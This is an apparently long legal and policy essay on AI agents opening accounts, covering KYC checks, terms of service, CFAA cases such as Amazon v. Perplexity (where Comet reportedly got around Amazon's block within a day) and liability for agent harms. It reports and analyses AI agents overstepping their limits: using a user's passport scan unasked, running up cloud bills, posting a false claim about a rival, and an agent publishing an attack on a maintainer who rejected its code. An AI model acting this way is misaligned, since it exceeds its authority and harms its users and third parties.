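The department could also order companies to refuse or restrict accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries where abuse was common. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

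The verification duty covers only foreign customers, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, therefore lists tracking the identity of all customers among the requirements. If an agent filled in the form for a Canadian florist, the provider would have to verify the florist. It would ask about nationality and probably little else if the florist were American.

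The proposal had not become a final rule by late 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed it as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reports, which removed part of the proposal's basis.

Since then, US policymakers have concentrated on large buyers of computing power, and on China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries, which was legal at the time. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that on 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' access to controlled technology over the internet. An earlier version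 had stalled in the Senate, and industry groups and foreign governments have opposed the new one.

The department then issued a narrower rule under its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the chips abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another arms-embargoed country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

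This rule covers the chips anywhere in the world, so a data centre in Malaysia or Norway may have to find out who ultimately owns its customers. In that respect it requires more than a simple identity check, which can stop at the company named on the form. But it applies only above a total of 12 million on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which score about 15,800 each. An agent that rents one machine to host a website, or even to run a copy of a language model, is far below this threshold.

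### Hard cases

When a verified person hands an account to an agent, KYC checks have still served their purpose if that purpose is to identify someone responsible. If a florist's agent sends a payment to the wrong supplier, the bank knows to contact the florist. But the bank may no longer be able to tell whether she is directing what happens in the account, a problem some banks have already encountered.

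Re-verifying customers later would help only partly. The FCC suggests that phone companies might do this when a dormant account suddenly makes many calls, or when a US company's traffic starts coming from abroad. Contacting the florist would show whether she knows what is happening, but it would not reliably show whether she has stopped paying attention to her agent, because she may confirm that everything is fine without looking.

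Suppose a programmer registers a company so that an agent can trade through it, gives the agent control of the company's email and website, and leaves it to sell phone cases. The company has a genuine name, address and taxpayer number, so it could pass a bank's basic check without anyone making a false statement. The records would list the programmer as its founder, but the programmer might have no part in any later decision.

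When a company signs up, how much the service learns depends on whether it asks who owns and controls the company. Ownership and control may become harder to establish from official records in the United States, because the Treasury intends to finalise a narrower version of its rule on reporting company ownership, according to Debevoise & Plimpton. Whether the company can shield the people behind it from liability is a separate legal question.

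This company would probably be flagged anyway under the FCC's proposed warning signs, which include a virtual office, a newly created website, a recent email address and payment in cryptocurrency. An honest business run largely by an agent could easily show all of these signs, as could a florist's new online shop, so although it is reasonable to check such customers more closely, the signs are a poor reason to refuse them.

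**An agent uses its user's documents without asking.** A florist keeps a scan of her passport among her files and asks her AI assistant to find cheaper banking. The assistant uses the scan to open an account in her name. The details are genuine and all belong to her, so the application would pass a database check. The bank would then hold her responsible for an account she didn't apply for and has never heard of.

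This is worse than an application with an invented identity. A bank that discovers a fake can close the account, but the florist would have to show that her own software acted without her permission. Asking the agent to find cheaper banking doesn't imply permission to use her passport, and even a general instruction to sign up for whatever the task needs would be a weak basis for using it. OpenAI's identity check offers some protection here because the company refuses scans and may require a selfie. Contacting her before activating the account would also help, as long as the message reaches her and not an inbox the agent manages.

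Many services offer a small amount of free storage, email or computing without an identity check, asking for little beyond an email address. If something goes wrong, the service may have no one to hold responsible. It can still reduce the damage by restricting the account, as AgentMail does with unconfirmed inboxes.

Lawmakers could extend KYC to free accounts. The 2021 executive order behind the Commerce proposal covers free and trial offerings as well as paid ones. Checking identity makes sense for a trial that includes a lot of computing credit, but a passport check for a free mailbox would cost the provider far more than it earns from most users.

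### Cost, exclusion and surveillance

When the Commerce Department first asked about know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud services in 2021, most commenters said compliance would be a burden. They said providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method but have no standard set of information beyond that. Some warned that foreign customers would move to non-US providers, and others said skilled attackers would avoid the checks anyway. The department accepted that costs would rise and tried to adjust its standards to a provider's size and risk.

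The i2Coalition, a trade group for hosting companies, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to meet the AI reporting duty by relying on customers' own certifications about AI models. Providers would then not have to inspect what customers run on rented machines, which most customers would hate. Nobody would have verified the certifications, although a false one could at least give prosecutors something to use afterwards.

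The sharpest objections are to identity checks for phone numbers. The digital-rights group EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the FCC to abandon its proposal. According to EFF, about 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government-issued photo ID of any kind. *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), comments by the privacy groups CDT and EPIC, puts the number without a current photo ID at over 7 million. People without homes would struggle to give a physical address, and people buying their first phone have no alternate number to give.

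Others have documents but good reason not to show them. CDT and EPIC give the example of a woman who needs a phone to escape an abusive partner and can't safely leave a record of where she lives. Phone companies have also been careless with the customer data they already hold. In 2021, thieves stole Social Security and driver's licence numbers from T-Mobile in a breach that affected about 77 million people. The proposal would require thousands of companies, many of them small, to store such numbers for years after a customer leaves.

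The FCC replies that these checks would deter some scammers and make the rest easier to find, and that banks have long collected similar information. EFF counters that a large share of robocalls come from overseas, so identifying every American caller would barely reduce them. It also suspects that the FCC really wants to end anonymous phones, because the FCC mentions helping the police investigate other crimes.

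For sign-up, the critics have the better argument. An ID record at the phone company would mostly help investigators already looking into a particular account, while the service would still receive only a code. Judging by Cambridge's figures, stricter rules could raise the price of mass registration. Refusing numbers from known bulk suppliers could also raise it, without requiring a database of everyone's ID.

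CDT and EPIC suggest that if the FCC insists on making companies keep identity records, it should require them only for high-volume or high-risk customers. The FCC has itself asked about a tiered approach, which also seems the best compromise for cloud services. A company renting hundreds of advanced chips has the resources to prove who it is and who owns it, while a student renting one small machine for an afternoon could be asked only for a payment card.

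Any threshold misses small purchases, which can also lead to serious harm. A provider can add up a customer's purchases only if it knows they belong to the same customer, and a light check doesn't establish that. Some of the worst conduct by agents so far has involved no large purchase. In the AISI incident, the agent used free GitHub accounts and email, which a rule for large buyers of computing power wouldn't have covered.

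## Terms of service and whether an agent can accept them

When an agent fills in a sign-up form, it also ticks the box that accepts the service's terms. One could argue that this doesn't create a contract, because a contract needs assent and software can't assent to anything.

If no contract formed when an agent accepted the terms, both sides would lose protection. A florist whose agent signed her up with a hosting company could ignore the cancellation fee, but the company could delete her online shop without breaching a contract. The company also couldn't sue for breach of its ban on automated registration, because accounts registered that way would have no contract.

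### Whose assent the click expresses

A contract requires assent, which courts judge by what people do rather than what they think. Someone who clicks "I agree" beside a clearly displayed link to the terms is normally bound even if they never open the link.

Software can't assent to a contract on its own account, because a program isn't a legal person and so can't be a party to one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law on acting for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. People can form a contract through an instrument that doesn't itself assent. When a drinks machine sells a can, for example, the contract is between the buyer and the machine's owner, even if the owner is asleep.

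US legislation takes the same approach. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person or with another electronic agent, even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms resulted.

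The term "electronic agent" is misleading because it refers to a tool, while an agent in the older legal sense is a person, such as an employee, with authority to act for someone else. UETA's drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, but in their official comments they anticipated AI that could act autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. The model law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another method of attribution.

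If a florist asks her agent to open an account, she is a party to the contract even if she never saw the checkbox for accepting the terms.

### When the person never knew

Section 14 of UETA allows a contract to exist without anyone's knowledge, but it doesn't determine whom the contract binds. A separate UETA rule attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which is the point in dispute when an agent signs up without approval. E-SIGN also depends on attribution but doesn't define it.

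Suppose the florist asks her assistant to compare delivery prices, and it registers her with a courier that charges a monthly minimum. The courier can argue that she chose the assistant, gave it her details and could have restricted it, while the courier had no way to know she wasn't the one typing. She can reply that she never asked for an account and that a tool's malfunction isn't her decision. Her position is weak if she had told the assistant to sign up for whatever it needed, and much stronger if she had told it not to register anywhere.

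The law on employees only partly helps here. An employer can be bound by an employee who exceeds his instructions if the employer led the other side to believe the employee had authority. But the courier didn't rely on the assistant's apparent authority, because it didn't know an assistant was involved.

Under the UN model law, the courier couldn't rely on the sign-up if the florist could not reasonably have expected it and the courier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. If the agent signed up through an ordinary web page, the courier would notice nothing unusual, so the florist would probably lose. If the agent had identified itself with a signed request, the courier would have had more reason to check with her. That seems a fair way to divide the risk, since a confirmation message is easy to send.

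Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. No person knew of the trades as they happened. The court held that the contracts were valid. To decide what the trader knew, it looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. That method suits a program that follows rules its author chose, but it works badly for a language model, because the model's developer never considered the courier.

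US courts have barely begun to address the question. In an August 2026 ruling, a federal appeals court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for what AI agents do (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

**Using the account afterwards.** Once the florist finds out, she may ratify what the agent did. Under the *Restatement*, she does this by agreeing to it in words or through conduct that reasonably implies agreement, which may include using the account. The contract then binds her as if she had authorised it from the start, provided she knew the important facts when she ratified it. She can't keep the benefits while rejecting the obligations.

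If she discovers the courier account, reads the prices and books three deliveries, she has probably ratified the sign-up, including any monthly charge already due. If the assistant books the deliveries and she knows nothing about the account, she hasn't ratified anything, even if a welcome message arrived in an inbox that only the assistant reads. The case is harder if a charge appears on her card statement for eight months and she doesn't complain. Silence isn't normally agreement, but it can count as agreement when a person has good reason to object, and a court might find that eight statements gave her good reason.

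Ratification traditionally applies to acts by a person who claimed to represent someone else, and a program isn't a person. A court could avoid this problem by treating her use of the account as a new acceptance. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company sent automated queries to a database every day and saw the terms with each reply, but argued that it had never agreed to them. A federal appeals court held that it had accepted the terms by continuing to take the data. Under ratification, the contract would start at the sign-up, but a new acceptance would start it only when she used the account herself, so she might not owe the charges from the months in between.

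### What the terms allow

Most terms were drafted with spammers' scripts in mind, rather than an AI agent working for a legitimate business such as a florist. The table compares the rules of four large services. Companies revise their terms often, so anyone relying on one of these clauses should check the current version.

| Service | Rule on automated registration | Type |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Only a human may create an account, and accounts registered by "automated methods are not permitted" | Ban, with an allowance for machine accounts |
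| Gmail | Users may not create accounts "by automated means" | Ban |
| Instagram | Users may not create accounts in an automated way "without our express permission" | Conditional permission |
| AWS | The customer agreement has no specific rule, but customers are generally responsible for all activity under their accounts | Silence |

GitHub allows accounts that do only automated work, but a person has to set up the account, accept the terms for it, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what it does. A programmer can therefore register an account and hand it to her agent, but she breaks the rule if the agent registers it at her request, even though the same agent ends up running the account. The distinction makes sense for GitHub, which wants to be sure that a particular person accepted responsibility.

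GitHub's wording is less clear about an agent that fills in the form and then waits for the programmer to read and accept the terms. She accepts them herself, which seems to be what GitHub cares about most, but software does much of the registering.

AWS's customer agreement doesn't address sign-ups by agents, so an agent that signs up doesn't break an express rule in it. AWS doesn't necessarily welcome such sign-ups, though, since InfoQ found that it still required a human to create the account.

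When an agent signs up for a service that bans automated registration, the click meant to accept the terms also violates them. One interpretation is that GitHub offers accounts only to people who register themselves, so an agent's click accepts nothing. The other is that a contract forms and the user immediately breaches it. The second is more useful to the service because it preserves the other terms, such as limits on the service's liability, and lets the service close the account under its own rules. GitHub treated the agents' accounts in the AISI incident as a breach of its terms. The first interpretation could also let a user avoid a bill because her own agent had broken the rules, which would be a strange result.

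### Breach of contract and unlawful access

If someone breaks a service's terms, the service can close the account or sue for its losses. Unlawful access is more serious because it can be a crime. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" or beyond what the authorisation covers. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The CFAA also lets victims sue, and a company in Amazon's position has to show at least $5,000 in damage, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the August ruling, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

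In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered whether a user's permission is enough to let a third party into the user's account. Power Ventures ran a site that brought people's social media accounts together, and it entered Facebook accounts with their holders' consent. It continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords, and that continuing after such a letter violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

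The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a database he was allowed to use, but for an improper purpose. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they are entitled to see.

In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), hiQ succeeded under the hacking statute but later lost on contract. It had collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization". Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that a lower court later found hiQ in breach of LinkedIn's user agreement, partly for using fake profiles. The case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction. Because the parties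 negotiated that outcome, the sum is a poor guide to what a court would award.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests how these rules apply to AI agents. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional Assistant that can shop for the user through their existing Amazon account. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. The browser on the user's own computer sends every request to Amazon.

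Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products could not operate in the Amazon store. According to the complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October, Amazon's lawyer sent a formal letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accusing Perplexity of refusing "to operate transparently". Amazon sued days later under the CFAA and California's broader counterpart to it.

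Amazon mainly objected that Perplexity hid the agent. Perplexity had declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In its complaint, quoted in a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that trespass is still unlawful when it involves "code rather than a lockpick". Amazon also objected that the Assistant would make shopping on its site worse. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and, according to FindLaw, argued that Amazon was more worried about customers seeing fewer advertisements than about security.

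In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order pending trial, though she thought the question was close. Following *Power Ventures*, she reasoned that Perplexity had permission from users, but not from Amazon, to enter the users' accounts. Within about a week, the Ninth Circuit paused the order while Perplexity appealed.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's, and that any intent to enter was that of the user who gave the instructions. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed each step inside a password-protected account.

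The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August 2026. It found that Perplexity's servers didn't communicate directly with Amazon's, and it rejected the idea that Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain entry. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool, "however advanced", so it was the user who accessed Amazon. *Power Ventures* was different, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), because that company's own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

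The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, courts are supposed to resolve doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour.

Amazon's objection still has some force. The ruling treats the company that chooses each click as uninvolved because the clicks go through someone else's computer. A rival product that made the same choices but ran its browser on its maker's servers might lose. It is troubling that the outcome could depend on an engineering decision most users would never notice. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does enough to help its users could cross some undefined line and become the one legally responsible.

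The judges limited their decision to the meaning of "access" on these facts. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its site through its terms of service. In September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, which left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, and that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about which computers contacted Amazon, it concerns the fact the August decision depended on. In May, Judge Chesney set the trial for 27 September 2027, according to *Amazon-Perplexity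 AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026).

Amazon has taken the same approach to Meta's agent, Muse, which it began blocking the day before it filed the new complaint. Amazon told customers who sent Muse to the store that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates its Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords.

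Relying on contract shifts attention to customers, because they accepted the terms. Goldman asks what Perplexity's success means for its users, since Amazon might now pursue them instead. He sees a danger in letting websites expose people to legal claims for ordinary browsing, but he also asks why the law shouldn't support a company that has clearly said it doesn't want agents.

### From existing accounts to new ones

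The Comet users in the case already had Amazon accounts, so they had accepted Amazon's conditions. A new applicant hasn't agreed to any terms until the click that accepts them, so before then a service that objects to an agent on its registration page can't claim breach of contract. It would have to rely on the CFAA or on claims such as trespass, which the Ninth Circuit left open.

The CFAA looks like a poor fit for a first sign-up. A registration page is open to the public, so under *hiQ* it is hard to see how loading it could be unauthorised, and the service itself grants further access when it accepts the application. An agent that gives a false name has deceived the service, which might amount to fraud, but it is less clear that its access is unauthorised. Opening a second account after the service has suspended the user or told her to stay away resembles *Power Ventures* much more closely.

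If the user asked for the account, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that she is the one who accessed the service. If the agent signed up without her approval, there may be no one who accessed it under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intent. A user who didn't know about the account didn't intend to access anything, and her agent isn't a person. If the agent runs in her own browser, as Comet does, the company behind it can argue that it never accessed the service either. The law firm Shumaker sees a similar problem with any statute that depends on what someone "knows" or "intends", since courts will have to decide whose knowledge and intent count when an agent acts.

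But many agents run outside the user's browser. When an operator runs an agent on computers it owns or rents, those computers contact the service directly. Ropes & Gray warns that this design could lead to a different result, so operators that register accounts from their own systems get much less protection from the August ruling than Perplexity did.

Part of the case concerns accounts that a company opens or controls itself. Judge Chesney's order barred Perplexity from "using, creating, or taking over" Amazon accounts for its agents, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, but that ban ended with the rest of the injunction. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon also alleges that an earlier Perplexity tool, Buy with Pro, placed customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If so, those accounts would give Amazon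 a more direct contract claim than Comet does, because whoever opened them for Perplexity would have had to accept Amazon's conditions.

The BOTS Act of 2016, a narrower federal law on event tickets, makes it illegal to get around a technical measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of sale. It covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. An agent can open one account and buy its user two concert tickets within the limit without breaking this law, but it would probably break the law if it opened ten accounts to get past a four-ticket limit, even if the user wanted every ticket. In its first cases under the Act, in 2021, the Federal Trade Commission accused three ticket brokers of using hundreds of Ticketmaster accounts, some in invented names, to get past such limits.

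## Who is liable for an account that an agent holds

Suppose a florist tells her AI assistant to promote her shop and gives it the shop's credit card number. A start-up runs the assistant on its own servers, using a model it rents from an AI company. The assistant opens three social media accounts in the shop's name. It also opens an account with a cloud company, rents powerful machines to make video ads, and leaves them running. Two weeks later, the florist gets a bill for $4,000. By then, several thousand people have seen a false claim on one of the social media accounts that a rival shop sprays its roses with a banned pesticide.

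The cloud company wants its money, and the rival wants compensation for lost customers. Neither can collect from the assistant, which is software and owns nothing. They have to seek payment from the florist, the start-up, the AI company or the services that host the accounts.

### Blaming the software

Any of these defendants might argue that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada tried a similar defense in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that a customer could buy a full-price ticket after a death in the family and apply for the bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had negligently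 misinformed its customer, and awarded about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

The *Moffatt* decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information on the airline's own website. An assistant that opens accounts at other companies is further from its operator's control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt* alongside *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a seller of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. *Mobley* is less relevant than it sounds because the alleged agent was the software company, not its software.

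California has gone further with a statute, AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The law prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In a California court, the rule would apply to the florist, the start-up and the AI company. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI to include systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", so an assistant that opens accounts qualifies.

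The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't before, and the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The florist can't defend herself by saying that the assistant did it, but she can argue that nobody could have foreseen it inventing a story about pesticide, which is close to the same defence.

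Blycha and colleagues argue that courts generally ask whether a defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, and that published incidents have already shown agents exceeding their instructions. This argument is convincing for an unwanted bill or a false accusation, but it would be less convincing for a harm that nobody had seen before.

### What the florist owes

The cloud company will pursue the florist first because her name is on the account. Its claim is strongest if the assistant had actual authority, which in agency law means that an agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. The assistant is legally a tool, so a court would have to adapt the test by asking how a sensible person would have understood the florist's instructions. Opening free social media accounts is an obvious way to promote a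 shop. Giving the assistant her card also implied that it could spend some money, but hardly $4,000 on video advertisements for a flower shop.

Apparent authority depends on what the florist's own conduct led the company to believe, and it helps the company only if the company knew it was dealing with an agent. If the assistant identified itself as an agent and presented her card, the company can point out that she gave the assistant the card.

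Card rules may not protect the florist either. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, and this generally covers small businesses too. But a charge isn't unauthorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, or if the cardholder benefited from it. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate ran up about $5,300, and an Alabama court held that the $50 liability limit didn't apply, even though the man had set a spending limit, which the florist never did.

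These rules were written for people using cards, and it isn't settled how they apply when software uses them. A debit card would probably protect her less, since the federal rules on unauthorised debits cover only consumer accounts and generally exclude spending by someone to whom the consumer gave the card. Winning a dispute with her bank would only reverse the payment, and the cloud company could still sue her for the debt. A spending cap like Stripe's would have helped her more than any of these protections, because it would have prevented most of the bill.

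The rival's defamation claim doesn't depend on whether anyone authorised a contract. In the United States, the rival generally has to show that a false statement of fact reached other people and harmed its reputation, and that the defendant was at least careless about whether the statement was true. The florist didn't write or see the post, so the florist's liability depends largely on whether a court compares the assistant to an employee or a tool.

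An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs the employer would have forbidden, but not for acts that serve none of the employer's purposes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wasn't liable for an employee's sexual assault on a patient. If the law treated the florist's agent like an employee, she would probably be liable for its attack on a rival however careful she had been, because the attack could easily serve the purpose of promoting her shop.

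If the assistant is only a tool, the rival has to show that the florist herself was careless. She was careless if she told it to be ruthless and never read its posts. If she chose a mainstream product, gave it sensible instructions and checked its posts regularly, the rival may have no claim against her. In either case, her position would be much worse if she learned that the post was false and left it up.

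### What the start-up owes

The florist's claim against the start-up depends first on their contract, which probably limits what the start-up has to pay. US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between parties to a contract, so suing for negligence may not get her more than the contract allows. She has a better case if the start-up advertised that the assistant would never spend money without asking, because the company would have misled her about its own product.

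The rival has no contract with the start-up but can sue it for negligence. The start-up chose the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided whether the assistant had to ask before opening an account or publishing a post. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes employers directly liable for carelessness in choosing or supervising staff, and the same idea fits operators of AI agents fairly well. An operator chooses carelessly if it picks a model known for inventing identities, and supervises carelessly if it answers all the model's questions with an automatic "use your best judgement".

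A well-known US test for negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that one assistant in 1,000 publishes a damaging falsehood about another business each year, and that each falsehood does $20,000 of harm. The expected harm is $20 per customer. If asking customers to approve any post that names another business would prevent all of it and cost $3 per customer in lost time, the start-up should have asked. If the rate were one in 10,000, the expected harm would be only $2, and leaving out the approval step would not be negligent on this test.

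The rival therefore needs to know how often these assistants go wrong, and the start-up has the records. She may get those records through a lawsuit, but a small shop might not be able to afford one.

Lawmakers could avoid this problem with strict liability, which would make the start-up pay even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for companies that deploy agents as an open question and warn that it could discourage people from using agents unless companies could practically manage and insure the risk. That is a real drawback, but someone bears the loss either way, and the start-up can spread it across thousands of subscriptions, while the rival has only her own shop to absorb it.

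### What the AI company owes

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive seems at first to meet the rival's needs. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Blycha and colleagues point out that the test for a defect also takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

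But the directive would not cover either loss in this example. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a cloud bill, or damage to reputation. A person whose assistant deleted her family photographs would have a much better claim than either florist.

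In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did, and it would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A rival in Europe now has to rely on national negligence and defamation law. She may not have lost much, since an assistant that promotes shops would probably not have counted as high-risk.

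Product liability in the United States has a similar gap, because it generally excludes purely financial losses. Courts also haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida treated the Character.AI app as a product for some claims in a case about a teenager's death.

The rival could also sue the AI company for defamation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT warned users that it could be wrong and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Readers of the pesticide post had no such warning. On the other hand, the AI company didn't choose the task or run the assistant.

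In September 2025, a Hamburg court provisionally ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. Grok had posted the claim from its own account on X. xAI both developed and operated Grok, so the order doesn't settle what a developer is liable for when another company runs the agent.

A negligence claim depends partly on what the AI company knew about its model. A developer whose own tests show a model creating fake identities can't easily claim to be surprised when the model does it again, although it can point out that the tests involved hacking rather than dealings with ordinary businesses such as flower shops. A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may clarify how much protection developers must provide. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by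 developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about safety. Because the case follows several alleged cyberattacks, a win for California might not help someone who was left with an unwanted bill.

### What the services owe

In the United States, the social network is unlikely to owe the rival anything. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects online services from liability as publishers of content that someone else provides, even if they leave it up after a complaint. In the EU, a service that hosts posts can lose its protection if it learns of illegal content and doesn't act promptly.

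Businesses don't usually have a duty to stop customers from spending too much, so the florist would probably have trouble arguing that the cloud company should never have let a new account run up $4,000 in two weeks. The terms of service will probably also say that she is responsible for everything done through the account.

GitHub requires a person to answer for each machine account, and it makes account holders responsible for content posted under their accounts, even by others. Its terms define a user to include anyone who directs how an account is used. But the terms are a contract with GitHub, so they don't give an outsider such as the rival a right to sue the account's owner. She mainly needs a service to give her the owner's name.

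### Finding the person responsible

The rival knows whom to sue because the accounts are in the shop's name. If the assistant had used invented names, she would have to find out who was behind them. In the United States, she could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make the network disclose the account's email and IP addresses. Many courts would first want evidence that her claim had merit, because people have a right to speak anonymously. She might then need further orders against the email provider and the company that owned the IP address. GitHub requires only a valid email address for a free personal account, and a real name is optional, so the search could easily end at an email account whose owner never had to identify themselves.

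In February 2026, an agent with a GitHub account, posting as MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. In an extract in the AI Incident Database, the agent attributes the decision to "insecurity, plain and simple" and accuses him of prejudice.

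The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes Shambaugh's search for the person responsible. GitHub's activity record showed that the account had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period. This was good evidence that software was doing the work, but it didn't show who owned it. Shambaugh publicly asked anyone running such an agent to check whether theirs was the one responsible, and said they could contact him anonymously.

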